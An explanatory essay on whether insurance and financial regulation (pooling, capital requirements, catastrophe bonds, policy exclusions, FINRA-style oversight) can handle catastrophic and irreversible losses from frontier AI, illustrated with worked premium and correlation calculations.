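# Insuring catastrophic risks, and what financial regulation can and cannot offer emerging technology

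## Insurance, financial regulation and three kinds of loss

In 2026 American insurers began filing clauses with state regulators to exclude generative AI claims from ordinary business liability policies, as Jergler reported in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). In July the Trump administration was considering basing a regulator for the most capable AI models on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

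Insurance and financial regulation both deal with losses that people cannot easily bear or prevent alone. An insurer collects a payment in advance and promises to pay for a specified loss if it happens. Financial regulators set rules for how banks, brokers and investment funds handle other people's money. They also punish firms that break those rules and, where they can, return money to the people who lost it. Lawmakers and companies now want to use both tools on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models, whose worst outcomes may include deaths on a large scale. Whether the tools suit AI depends on how they work. The example of a single house is enough to explain insurance.

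### An insurance contract on one house

Around 5% of insured American homeowners file a claim in a given year, and the average payout for property damage between 2018 and 2022 was $15,747, according to industry figures in PropertyCasualty360 (2024). Multiplying the two gives the expected loss, the average amount an insurer would pay per house per year if it covered a very large number of similar houses:

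expected loss = frequency × severity = 0.05 × $15,747 ≈ $787

Frequency here means the number of claims per insured house per year, and severity means the average cost of a claim. LexisNexis (2022) uses both terms this way for US home insurance, and calls the average amount insurers paid per house per year the "loss cost". The $787 is rough because the 5% counts claims of every kind, including some that insurers turn down, while the payout figure covers only property damage.

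The average loss is $787 per house per year, but hardly any family ever loses that amount. In most years a family loses nothing, and in a bad year it may lose a kitchen or the whole house (fire and lightning claims averaged $83,991). An insurer with 10,000 such houses can expect about 500 claims and $7.9 million in payouts, and the total will stay close to that each year as long as many houses aren't damaged at once.

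The premium, or price of the policy, has to exceed the expected loss because the insurer must also pay staff, agents' commissions and claims adjusters, and earn a return for shareholders. The extra is called the loading. If the loading takes up 30 cents of every premium dollar, the premium for an expected loss of $787 is $787 divided by 0.7, or about $1,125, of which $338 is loading. Over a lifetime, the average family will pay in more than it gets back. It still buys the policy because $338 a year is a modest price for not having to face the cost of a new house alone.

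An insurer pays only up to the policy limit. If a family's house costs $300,000 to rebuild and the limit is $250,000, the family must pay the other $50,000. Such a gap is unpleasant for a household but usually small compared with what the insurer pays. For the biggest AI companies, the gap could be far larger than the payout. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, sells a policy against errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, while insurers who specialize in AI put these companies' potential liabilities in the tens and perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. Those insurers sell coverage, which gives them some reason to estimate high. But even if the liability were $10 billion, a $50 million policy would cover only half of one percent of it.

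Insurers buy insurance too, called reinsurance. Suppose all 10,000 houses are in one coastal county, and a reinsurer has agreed to pay the part of a year's claims between $15 million and $75 million. A hurricane destroys 400 houses, each insured up to a limit of $250,000, so claims total $100 million. The insurer pays the first $15 million and the reinsurer pays the next $60 million. The last $25 million is above the reinsurance contract's upper limit, so the insurer pays that too. In total, the insurer pays $40 million in a year when it collected $11.25 million in premiums.

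An exclusion is a clause that removes a category of loss from a policy. American homeowners' policies generally exclude flood, so after a hurricane the insurer pays for a roof torn off by the wind but not for a ground floor flooded by the sea. The exclusion keeps the premium down because the insurer does not have to charge for the expected cost of floods. The family still carries that risk, and if it cannot, a mortgage lender, a charity or the government may end up doing so. Generative AI exclusions work the same way. A business keeps its liability policy, but the policy does not cover claims for injury or damage arising from generative AI. Older policies were drafted without AI in mind and leave open whether they cover such claims. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* explains that the industry calls this kind of unplanned and unpriced protection "silent" coverage.

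### Rules about behavior and rules about solvency

Financial regulation has two main branches. Conduct regulation governs how firms treat their customers and behave in markets. Prudential regulation concerns whether firms can pay what they owe.

Conduct regulation applies, for example, when a broker tells a retired client that a risky fund is as safe as a savings account. She invests $50,000 and loses $20,000 when the fund falls, while the broker earns a $2,500 commission. A regulator that proves the deception can order the broker to repay the client's $20,000 (restitution) or give up the $2,500 gain (disgorgement). Disgorgement alone would leave most of her loss uncompensated. The regulator can also fine the broker and ban them from the business.

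In the American brokerage industry, much of this work falls to FINRA, a self-regulatory organization (SRO), which is a private body funded by the industry. Its rules are binding, and as Lawfare describes the model, the government can approve or modify them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA. According to the Cato Institute (2026), such bodies can investigate member firms, judge whether they broke the rules, fine them and shut them out of the market. Most brokerage firms can hardly operate without belonging to FINRA, so expulsion can put a firm out of the industry.

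Prudential regulation addresses the risk that a bank will lose its depositors' money, even if it deceives nobody. Suppose a bank has lent out $100 million. Depositors supplied $92 million of it and shareholders the other $8 million, which is the bank's capital. If $5 million of the loans go bad, the shareholders bear the loss and the depositors are still safe. If $10 million go bad, the capital is gone and the bank is $2 million short of what it owes its depositors. A capital requirement obliges the bank to keep its capital above a set minimum. Supervisors may also run stress tests to estimate whether that capital would absorb the losses from, for example, a deep recession. They can ask for more capital without showing that the bank has done anything wrong.

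The two cases also differ in timing. The regulator acts against the broker *ex post*, after the client has lost her money, whereas the capital requirement binds the bank *ex ante*, before any loan has failed. But each branch of regulation can act at either stage. Conduct regulators license brokers before they meet a client, and deposit insurance pays out after a bank has failed. Ex post penalties can also prevent further losses, because a broker who expects to be penalized for lying has a reason not to lie. That effect depends on the broker expecting to be caught and having enough to lose.

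Members of Congress have proposed both ex post and ex ante rules for AI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) covers two of the bills. The AI Agent Accountability Act is an ex post measure that would allow lawsuits against the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents. The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce an ex ante power to suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a framework modeled on banking, which she has not yet introduced as a bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), it would make AI companies obtain a public charter and would require federal approval of high-risk systems before their release.

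By early December 2026, the federal government and the leading companies had agreed to something much lighter. The accord that the heads of six technology companies signed with President Trump in September is voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Under it, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor of model safety by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Such an audit is ex ante oversight, but unlike a bank's capital requirement, it is not compulsory.

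### Recoverable, catastrophic and irreversible losses

A recoverable loss is one that money paid afterwards can largely make good. For example, if the broker's client gets her $20,000 back with interest, she is close to where she would have been had the broker told the truth, although the repayment doesn't make up for her months of worry.

A catastrophic loss is so large, or hits so many parties at once, that it threatens the solvency of whoever must pay for it. The hurricane is catastrophic for the county insurer if that insurer holds $30 million in capital and owes $40 million, but a global reinsurer could easily pay the same amount. Whether a loss is catastrophic in this sense depends on who pays, so it can stop being catastrophic when a richer party takes it on. Politicians and AI companies often use "catastrophic" more loosely, for any event that is terrible enough, and it helps to distinguish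 the two meanings when a bill or a company's safety policy depends on the word.

An irreversible loss is one that no later payment or repair can undo. A lethal engineered pandemic, in which someone alters or builds a pathogen to spread and kill, would cause many such losses. In an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law lists bioweapon development among the risks of highly capable AI models, along with cyber threats, mass surveillance and models that escape human control.

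"Catastrophic" and "irreversible" are separate properties, though they are easy to confuse because the pandemic is both. A hurricane can cause enough property damage to bankrupt every insurer in a state, but money can still fully compensate for that damage because builders can replace the houses. A single death is irreversible, yet life insurers routinely cover it without endangering themselves, because deaths in a large population are fairly predictable and, outside wars and epidemics, mostly happen one at a time.

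Life insurance replaces income for the people who depended on the person who died, though it cannot restore the person. Liability also encourages prevention, since an employer who would have to pay for a fatal accident has a reason to put a guard on the machine. Payment therefore keeps some uses even when a loss is irreversible, as long as there are survivors to receive it and a solvent party to pay. A severe enough pandemic could eliminate both, along with the courts that enforce liability.

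AI can cause all three kinds of loss. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* concedes that insurance may become largely irrelevant if AI does harm on a civilizational scale, but argues that most AI events could be severe without reaching that point. In one of its examples, an AI agent makes unauthorized transactions, and the loss is recoverable if the sums are traceable and the responsible firm is solvent. In another, an AI-enabled cyberattack spreads through a supplier shared by thousands of companies. This could be catastrophic for their insurers, as the hurricane was, even though most of the damage is financial. In a third, a robot injures a worker. The harm to that worker may be irreversible, and employers already insure against such injuries.

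The heads of the AI companies have spoken of much worse. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in 2025 that he saw a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", and Elon Musk of xAI told Fox News in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction", according to AP. An insurer could not use either statement to do the kind of calculation behind the $1,125 premium. The 5% in the house example comes from a long record of claims, while Amodei's 25% is one well-informed man's judgment about something that has never happened, and nobody has an estimate of the loss to multiply it by. This does not mean that his judgment is wrong or the danger is small.

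What conditions must a loss meet for insurance or after-the-fact enforcement to control it, and which emerging technologies cause losses that meet them? "Control" means both compensating the people who suffer the loss and giving whoever creates the risk a reason to take care. Current policy advice relies on an answer but does not always state it. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes government measures to build up a market for AI insurance, which he sees as a way to speed up adoption. That aim is reasonable if the losses that hold businesses back are mostly ones an insurer can price and pay. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, allows self-regulatory bodies a narrow role in AI but insists that they cannot replace public oversight. How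 narrow that role should be depends partly on how much of the harm from AI a regulator could put right afterward.

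## Why some risks cannot be pooled at an affordable price

An insurer that covers 10,000 houses can predict a year's claims to within a few percent when the losses are unrelated, as a kitchen fire in one house is to a burst pipe in another. Insurers call this pooling. Combining many separate losses makes the average far steadier than any one of them. Pooling fails when a hurricane hits 400 houses at once, and selling more policies along the same coast doesn't help, because the same storm can hit those houses too.

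### The limit of pooling

Suppose an insurer sells n policies that all carry the same risk. The standard deviation, s, measures how much the yearly loss on one policy typically differs from its average. The correlation, r, measures how closely the losses on any two policies move together. It is 0 when a loss on one policy makes a loss on the other no more likely, and 1 when the two policies always incur losses together.

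Variance is the square of the standard deviation. To get the variance of the insurer's total loss, add s² for each of the n policies and rs² for each of the n(n − 1) pairs (every pair counts twice, once in each order). Dividing the total loss by n gives the average loss per policy and divides the variance by n²:

variance of the average loss = (ns² + n(n − 1)rs²) / n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

As the insurer sells more policies, (1 − r)/n shrinks toward zero, so the variance falls toward s²r but never below it.

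If an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss, the fair premium, equal to the expected loss, is $10,000 per policy. The standard deviation of the loss on a single policy is $1 million × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about $99,500. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation of the average loss per policy is about $1,000, a tenth of the premium. If the correlation between the losses on any two policies is 0.1, it is about $31,500, more than three times the premium. Selling a million policies instead would reduce the standard deviation of the average to about $100 if the losses are independent, but by only about $14 if they are correlated.

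Even a correlation of 0.1 can produce a very large loss in a single year. The insurer would face that correlation if a storm struck about one year in eleven and destroyed about 11% of the houses, with no losses in other years. It would collect $100 million in fair premiums every year, pay nothing in most years, and owe about $1.09 billion in a storm year. Over a century or two its premiums would match its claims, but it might go out of business before then.

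### What it costs to keep money ready

Insurers must hold enough money to cover a year of heavy losses before it comes. Solvency II, the European Union's rulebook for insurers, sets the acceptable chance of insolvency at 0.5% a year (Kousky, 2018), so an insurer must be able to pay its claims in 199 years out of 200.

With independent losses, claims on the 10,000 policies will exceed about $127 million only once in 200 years, so the insurer needs roughly $27 million in capital on top of its fair premiums. If shareholders want 8% a year for that capital, it costs about $2.2 million a year, or a little over $200 per policy. With the storm, the insurer needs roughly $1 billion in capital, which costs $80 million a year, or $8,000 per policy. Before expenses, a policy's price is about $10,200 with independent losses and $18,000 with the storm, although each house is equally likely to be destroyed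 in both cases.

Economists often assume that losing a given share of one's wealth hurts equally whether one is rich or poor. On that assumption, a homeowner with $1.5 million in total wealth, including the $1 million house, would pay at most about $16,400 for full coverage. She would buy the policy at $10,200 but refuse it at $18,000. An owner with $3 million would pay at most about $12,100, because the house is a smaller share of her wealth. Going without catastrophe insurance can therefore be a reasonable decision, even for an owner who knows the odds exactly.

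The effect is stronger for rarer and larger losses. Reinsurers sell coverage in layers, such as the slice from $15 million to $75 million in the hurricane example. Consider a $10 billion layer with a 1% chance each year of a total loss and a 99% chance of no loss. If $10 billion in capital must stand behind it, at an annual cost of 8%, then:

price = expected loss + cost of capital = $100 million + $800 million = $900 million

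The buyer pays nine times the expected loss and gets nothing back in 99 years out of 100. Most of that price compensates investors for keeping their money at risk, though Kousky points out that such rates can seem overly high in good years.

The $900 million price applies if the capital backs nothing else. Suppose a reinsurer covers ten layers of this size against ten unrelated disasters, such as a Florida hurricane and a Japanese earthquake. The chance that two or more strike in the same year is about 0.43%, which is within the European limit of 0.5%, so the same $10 billion can back all ten. Each layer then bears $80 million of the capital cost instead of $800 million, and its price falls to $180 million. This is why reinsurers operate worldwide, and why a new kind of risk is cheap to add if it is unrelated to the ones they already hold. A risk that tends to cause losses in the same years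 as the others needs its own capital.

### Why insurers do not save up for disasters

An insurer covering a $10 billion disaster at the fair premium of $100 million a year would need a century to collect enough to pay for it, and the disaster could come in the first year. Jaffee and Russell (1996), in *Catastrophe Insurance, Capital Markets and Uninsurable Risks*, argue that this is the main reason private catastrophe insurance fails in the United States. They accept that the usual explanations, such as imprecise estimates of the risk, play some part. But insurers could in principle cover rare disasters with premiums from the years without one, if they had enough capital to survive an early disaster.

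They give four reasons why insurers did not hold that capital. Accounting rules did not let an insurer set up a reserve against a disaster that had not yet happened. Money left over from a quiet year therefore counted as profit, and the tax system gave no incentive to keep it. A company holding a lot of cash also attracted takeover bids, and its managers feared losing control of the firm. Finally, state regulators were reluctant to approve higher premiums for a company that already looked rich.

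After the 1994 Northridge earthquake in Los Angeles, 93% of insurers either left the California homeowners' market or strictly limited the policies they sold, according to *Catastrophe Insurance, Capital Markets, and Uninsurable Risk*, Reimer's synopsis of a 1997 article by Jaffee and Russell. California had required insurers to offer earthquake coverage alongside homeowners' policies and had controlled the rates they could charge, so an insurer that wanted to avoid earthquake risk had to stop selling homeowners' policies.

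Evidence from the reinsurance market of the same decade supports the same conclusion. *The market for catastrophe risk* reports that most insurers bought relatively little reinsurance against the very largest events, and that premiums for it were high relative to expected losses. In theory, insurers should want this protection most, since the largest events can ruin them. Of eight possible explanations, the study finds limits on the supply of capital the most convincing.

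If Jaffee and Russell are right, governments can help catastrophe insurance considerably by changing tax and accounting rules. Their argument is strongest for earthquakes and hurricanes, where insurers can roughly estimate the losses they are saving for. A tax-free reserve would make it cheaper to hold $10 billion against AI losses, but it would not help anyone decide whether that was the right amount.

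### Losses without a typical size

In the examples so far, no policy could cost more than $1 million and no layer more than $10 billion. Many natural catastrophes are harder to describe because their losses have fat tails: the chance of a loss falls only slowly as its size increases. For large enough losses, a common way to write this is

probability that the loss exceeds x = k / x^α

where k and α are constants and a smaller α means a fatter tail. If α is 2, doubling the size of a loss makes it four times less likely. A loss above $1 billion that comes once in 100 years implies a loss above $2 billion once in 400 years and a loss above $10 billion once in 10,000. For quantities that follow a bell curve, such as adult height, extremes vanish much faster. The chance of exceeding the average by three standard deviations is about 1 in 740, while the chance of exceeding it by six is about 1 in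 a billion.

When α is 2 or less, the variance is infinite, so the pooling formula no longer applies because it needs a finite s. When α is 1 or less, even the expected loss is infinite. At α = 1, for example, a loss ten times larger is one-tenth as likely, so each tenfold increase in size adds as much to the average as the one before. Real losses are limited, if only by the amount of property there is to destroy, and policy limits cap the insurer's share at a lower level. But the average still depends heavily on a few enormous events. An insurer with thirty years of records may not have seen one, in which case it will set its premium far too low.

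Correlation can mislead insurers in a similar way. An insurer that covers houses and cars in the same county will find little connection between their losses in most years, since house fires do not cause traffic accidents. But a hurricane can damage both at once by tearing off roofs and flooding garages. Statisticians use the term "tail dependence" when extreme losses tend to occur together even if ordinary losses do not. Suppose houses and cars each have a terrible year once a century. If those years are unrelated, both will have one in the same year about once in 10,000 years. If half of the terrible years are shared, this will happen about once in 200 years. Twenty years of ordinary claims would hardly help an insurer tell these cases apart.

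Businesses that use AI may suffer losses together because they depend on the same few providers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers account for over 80% of deployments of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build their products. If a hospital, a law firm and a freight company all rely on the same model, a defect in it could cause losses at all three in the same week. An insurer might reasonably treat them as a diversified group, because they otherwise have little in common and their past claims, which arose before they shared a model, would not reveal the connection.

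### When no insurer wants to go first

Fat tails can also keep insurers out of a market even when it has enough capital to serve everyone. *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets* (Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, 2009) models this problem mathematically.

Imagine four insurers with $1 billion in capital each. Each covers a different region, which has a 1% chance every year of a disaster that costs $3 billion. An insurer on its own fails if its region is hit, so its chance of failing is 1% a year. If two of them agree to split all their losses, each will owe $1.5 billion whichever region is hit, which is more than either has. The agreement therefore roughly doubles each insurer's chance of failing, to about 2%. If all four share their losses, a single disaster costs each of them $750 million and they all survive. They fail only if at least two regions are hit in the same year,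 which has about a 0.06% chance of happening.

Four insurers may each be much safer pooling their risks than standing alone, even if a pool of only two would be riskier than no pool. An insurer that doubts the others will join then has good reason to stay out, and if all of them reason this way, the pool never forms. Ibragimov and his coauthors show that this trap may arise when losses have fat tails and insurers have limited liability, meaning that their owners cannot lose more than they put in. They suggest that a central agency may have to coordinate the insurers. Their result does not show that any particular market is empty for this reason, and insurers may also stay away because a risk is too expensive to insure.

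Buyers can contribute to the problem too. *Catastrophe insurance equilibrium with correlated claims* (2015) models customers who know that they will all claim at the same time. At low prices, demand in the model can increase as the price rises, unlike demand for most goods. A company that sells very cheap hurricane policies may run out of money after a hurricane, so a higher price can make its promise to pay more believable. The model has a stable outcome in which the market fails altogether.

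### Setting a price without knowing the odds

The calculations above all start from a known probability, usually 1%. For a new technology, nobody may know whether the true probability is 0.1% or 10%. Economists call this ambiguity, to distinguish it from risk, where the odds are known.

Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, surveyed actuaries, who calculate recommended premiums, and underwriters, including some at reinsurance companies, who decide whether to offer coverage and what to charge. They distinguished risks by whether experts agree on the probability of a loss and on its size. Life and car insurance have well-known probabilities and losses. With playground accidents, insurers know roughly how often children get hurt but not how much a court will award. A satellite's failure rate may be unclear, but its owner knows what it cost. Earthquakes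 and leaking underground fuel tanks are uncertain in both ways, and insurers like these risks least.

All three groups recommended considerably higher premiums when the probability was ambiguous, the size of the loss was uncertain, or both. Some respondents volunteered that they would rather not insure such risks at all. Fifteen of the actuaries surveyed said they had started from the expected loss and then raised the price for ambiguity or uncertainty.

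The article includes two of the actuaries' written calculations. One actuary, pricing a $100,000 loss with an ambiguous probability of about 1%, multiplied the expected loss of $1,000 by 100/70 and rounded the result up to $1,450. Kunreuther and colleagues present this as an adjustment to the expected value, but it is weak evidence that the actuary disliked ambiguity, because an insurer would also multiply by 100/70 to add an ordinary loading of 30 cents in the premium dollar. The other actuary's notes are stronger evidence. For a $100,000 loss with a well-established probability of 35%, the actuary recommended exactly $35,000. When the probability was 35% but ambiguous, the actuary recommended $43,750. The notes label the extra 25% a "Conf factor", presumably short for confidence.

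Charging more for ambiguity may be a mistake on a single policy, because disagreement between experts need not change the expected loss. In the article's example, one expert puts the chance of a $1,000 loss at 10% and another puts it at 30%. An insurer who trusts both equally will use 20%, so the expected loss is $200, the same as if both experts had said 20%. The article attributes the higher prices partly to psychology and careers, because managers expect others to scrutinize their decisions and they suffer personally if the company fails.

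But there is also a sound reason for the insurer to charge more, which becomes clear if it sells 10,000 of these policies. If the first expert is right, it will receive about 1,000 claims, and if the second is right, about 3,000. The insurer does not know which, and selling more policies will not make the gap any smaller in proportion. Its ignorance about the common probability has the same effect as a correlation of about 0.06 between the policies.[^]

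For ordinary risks, this kind of correlation goes away with experience. After one year, the insurer can count its claims and see which expert was closer. For a disaster that happens once a century, it may have to wait several lifetimes. AI failures may be frequent, but the technology changes before insurers can learn from them. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months, and conclude that actuarial models will always lag behind. At that rate, claims from two years ago concern systems that could manage tasks only 1/64 as long. The problem with old data is real, although Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance and would profit from the report's recommended alternative of pricing policies partly on technical tests.

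Insurers can sometimes use tests in place of a claims record. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that at least a quarter of underground tanks were leaking, and a cleanup could cost anywhere from $7,500 to more than $1 million. Few insurers would cover them, but a test costing about $1,000 could show whether a particular tank was leaking. No test yet shows as clearly whether an AI model will fail. A model can pass every test its developer thinks of and still fail when millions of people use it in ways the developer did not foresee.

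### Berliner's criteria, applied to four risks

Insurance scholars often judge whether a risk is insurable by criteria associated with Baruch Berliner's 1982 work. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists eight of them: randomness of loss, maximum possible loss, average loss per event, loss exposure (roughly, how often losses occur), information asymmetry between insurer and customer, the premium, coverage limits, and compatibility with public policy. The paper condenses these into six conditions, which also apply to risks unrelated to AI.

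| Condition | Car accidents | Hurricanes | Cyberattacks | Failure of one widely used AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses are random | Mostly | Yes | Partly, since attackers choose their targets | Yes, if the failure is accidental |
| Insurers can estimate probability and cost | Yes, from very large numbers of claims | Largely, from records and physical models | Partly, as methods of attack change | Partly, from a short record of incidents |
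| Losses are independent | Largely | Only between distant regions | Not among firms that share software | No |
| The maximum loss is bounded | Yes | Yes, by the property in the storm's path | Hard to establish | No clear bound |
| The premium is acceptable to both sides | Yes | Often, with reinsurance | Often, for limited coverage | No |
| Customers do not cause the loss or grow careless | Mostly, with deductibles | Largely, though coverage may encourage building on the coast | Partly, as weak security invites attack | Largely, for firms that only use the model |

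Car insurance comes close to the ideal. Accidents are common and mostly independent of one another, and a deductible gives drivers a reason to be careful. Hurricane losses within a region fail the condition of independence, yet private insurers cover a great deal of wind damage. A risk that fails one condition can still be insurable if the insurer can work around the problem, as it can for hurricanes by seeking customers in other parts of the world.

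Distance between customers protects an insurer less against cyberattacks than against natural disasters. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread between companies in many countries, and some of them claimed under property policies written without malware in mind. Attackers also study defenses and adapt to them, so last year's losses are a poor guide to next year's, even if nothing about the customer has changed.

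Some AI risks are easier to insure than others. Leung and colleagues find that losses from hallucination, when a model makes up facts, and from model drift, when its performance decays as conditions change, meet all six conditions. If a retailer's chatbot invents a discount, the retailer loses a modest sum and its insurer can treat the claim much like one for any other business error. But if the mistake comes from a flaw in a model that thousands of retailers use, many of them could suffer losses at once. Leung and colleagues found no publicly advertised policy that covers the accumulation of such losses across many insurers. They cite Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who says that insurers may be able to absorb one very large loss but cannot readily price "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

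They call the maximum loss from a shared model unbounded because the number of users is large and growing. An individual insurer can still limit its own share by selling policies with low limits and counting how many of its customers use each model. But the total damage has no clear bound, and most of it would then stay with the users. They also see little moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss, because users have no control over how the provider behaves. That is true of a retailer that rents a model, but not of the company that trained it, which decides how long to test the model and when to release it.

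### Why catastrophe bonds work for hurricanes

Large natural disasters are the best evidence that correlated risks can be insured. Reinsurers have long covered these disasters, and since the 1990s other investors have too, mainly through catastrophe bonds.

In a typical catastrophe bond, investors might pay $100 million into a separate company set up for the purpose, which keeps the money in safe assets. The insurer pays that company a premium, which goes to the investors on top of the interest from those assets. If a specified disaster happens before the bond expires, the insurer gets some or all of the $100 million. Otherwise the investors get it back. The insurer does not have to worry that its counterparty will go bankrupt after the disaster, because the money has already been set aside.

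These bonds can lower the cost of capital. A reinsurer that specializes in Florida hurricanes may fail after one bad season, while a pension fund that puts half a percent of its assets into hurricane bonds can lose that entire investment without much harm. Hurricane losses are also largely unrelated to stock market returns, so the bonds diversify the fund's investments. The fund may therefore accept a lower return. If investors wanted 4% a year instead of 8% for backing the $10 billion layer, its annual price would fall from $900 million to $500 million, which is still five times the expected loss.

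The market for catastrophe bonds took time to develop. In 1996 the investment bank Merrill Lynch structured a $500 million offering of bonds tied to the hurricane losses of USAA, a large American home and car insurer, according to *The Future of Global Reinsurance* (1996). Reimer explains that traders had shown little interest in the Chicago Board of Trade's earlier catastrophe futures and options because few wanted to take the side that would pay after a disaster. Jaffee and Russell judged in 1996 that the new instruments did not yet supply enough capital to meet a large loss. The obstacles they described were not permanent, and by 2025 investors held tens of billions of dollars in catastrophe bonds.

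Investors buy these bonds because they can estimate the risk. Hurricanes have left a long record of wind speeds, landfalls and insurance claims. Where the record is thin, modelers can simulate thousands of possible storms from what meteorologists know about the atmosphere, and use engineering data to estimate the damage each would do to buildings in its path. The damage is also limited, because a storm weakens over land and the insured property on a given stretch of coast has a total value that can be calculated.

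A catastrophe bond for AI would need a measurement comparable to wind speed, one that investors can verify quickly and that closely tracks the insured damage. Leung and his coauthors think no such bonds have appeared because nobody has found that measurement. A bond could pay out if a major model went offline for more than a day, but it would pay nothing if the model stayed online and gave thousands of businesses subtly wrong answers for a month, which might cost them far more. Insurers call this mismatch between payouts and losses "basis risk".

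AI bonds might also be less attractive to pension funds than hurricane bonds, whose losses are largely unrelated to the stock market. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with only about $100 billion in direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of economic output if it set off a slowdown. Share prices would probably fall too, especially those of the technology companies in which most pension funds already hold large stakes. A fund would then lose money on the bond and its shares at the same time, so it would want a much higher return for holding the bond.

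## How insurance contracts exclude catastrophic losses

Reinsurance and catastrophe bonds let an insurer cover a correlated risk and share the losses. An insurer can also refuse the risk by adding an exclusion to the policy, which takes a page of drafting and no extra capital. How much coverage the exclusion removes depends on its exact wording and, if the customer disputes it in court, on how a judge interprets that wording.

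### How an exclusion works

Suppose a hotel's generative AI chatbot tells a guest that a dish contains no nuts. The kitchen has also forgotten to mark the nuts on the menu. The guest eats the dish, is hospitalized and sues the hotel. The hotel's liability policy covers injuries to guests but excludes some injuries connected with generative AI.

An exclusion's trigger is the thing or event it names, here generative AI. Policies usually define the trigger, but lawyers can dispute the definition. For example, a chatbot that only picks from prewritten answers may not count as generative.

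A causal phrase then links the trigger to the loss. If the policy excludes injuries "caused by" generative AI, the hotel can argue that the real cause was the unmarked menu. "Arising out of" is broader. The Texas Supreme Court held in *Utica National v. American Indemnity* (2004) that these words require only that the loss would not have happened but for the excluded thing, whereas "due to" requires a more direct cause. If the guest would otherwise have asked a waiter, her injury arose out of the chatbot's answer, even if the kitchen was more to blame. Hamilton Insurance Group has used the still broader phrase "in any way involving" generative AI, according to Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*. The law firm Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* advises businesses to negotiate such phrases out of their policies and to ask for an exception for incidental uses of AI.

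In court, the policyholder has to show that the loss falls within the policy's general promise of coverage. The insurer then has to show that the exclusion applies, and this burden can decide the case. In January 2026, Delaware's highest court ordered Chubb and AIG to cover a shareholder settlement by the audio company Harman. Their policies excluded settlements that merely raise the price shareholders get when someone buys their company, but the insurers had not shown that this settlement did so (Bloomberg Government, *Chubb, AIG Lose Bid to Reverse M&A ‘Bump Up’ Insurance Ruling*, 2026).

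American courts also read exclusions narrowly and resolve unclear wording against the insurer that wrote it. If any claim in a lawsuit might be covered, the insurer generally has to pay to defend the whole suit. The hotel's insurer might therefore have to pay its legal costs because the guest also complained about the menu. Courts may also refuse to read an exclusion so broadly that it leaves little of the coverage the customer bought. An AI exclusion could have that effect if AI becomes part of nearly everything a business does. Policyholder Pulse makes these points on behalf of policyholders, and an insurer's lawyer would stress that courts often enforce clear exclusions as written.

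Most exclusions start as a standard form. In the United States the main source is the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk. Its forms underlie roughly 82% of American property and casualty policies, according to a law firm cited in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Insurers file with state regulators any forms they may want to use. Under the "file-and-use" laws of some states, an insurer may treat a form as approved if the regulator does not reject it by a deadline. An underwriter then decides whether to attach the form to a particular customer's policy, usually at renewal. Big “I”, an association of independent insurance agents, calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool" in *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, because an insurer can hold an approved exclusion without using it.

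### Why insurers exclude a loss

Insurers exclude floods from homeowners' policies largely because flood losses are correlated. AI risks are often difficult to insure because insurers do not know the probability of a loss. More claims data could solve that problem, but it would not make flood losses less correlated.

Other exclusions deal with moral hazard. A homeowner who burns down her own house cannot collect, because the insurance would give her a reason to do it. Leung and colleagues put "AI-washing", in which a company lies to investors about its AI, in the same category. They point out that private liability insurance has never covered deliberate misrepresentation, so an AI exclusion changes little for such claims.

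Some exclusions exist because another policy covers the loss, not because the risk is too dangerous to insure. For example, homeowners' policies exclude most car accidents because drivers buy car insurance, which insurers can price using a person's driving record.

Insurers may have several of these motives at once when they exclude AI. Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's AI forms, told Jergler that without exclusions, underwriters might "just walk away from the risk." Lam has an interest in defending the forms, but his argument is plausible. An insurer that can exclude AI from a hotel's policy may be willing to keep covering ordinary risks such as wet floors and broken elevators.

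### Nuclear accidents, war, terrorism, viruses and cyberattacks

When American utilities planned the first commercial nuclear reactors in the 1950s, insurers had no accidents to learn from. A 1957 study for the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Insurers excluded nuclear losses from ordinary policies before any such accident had happened. The standard homeowners' form excludes nuclear reaction, radiation and radioactive contamination "however caused", which leaves little room to argue about causes. After the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania in 1979, the plant's specialist insurers paid evacuated families' expenses under a separate system that Congress had set up for nuclear liability.

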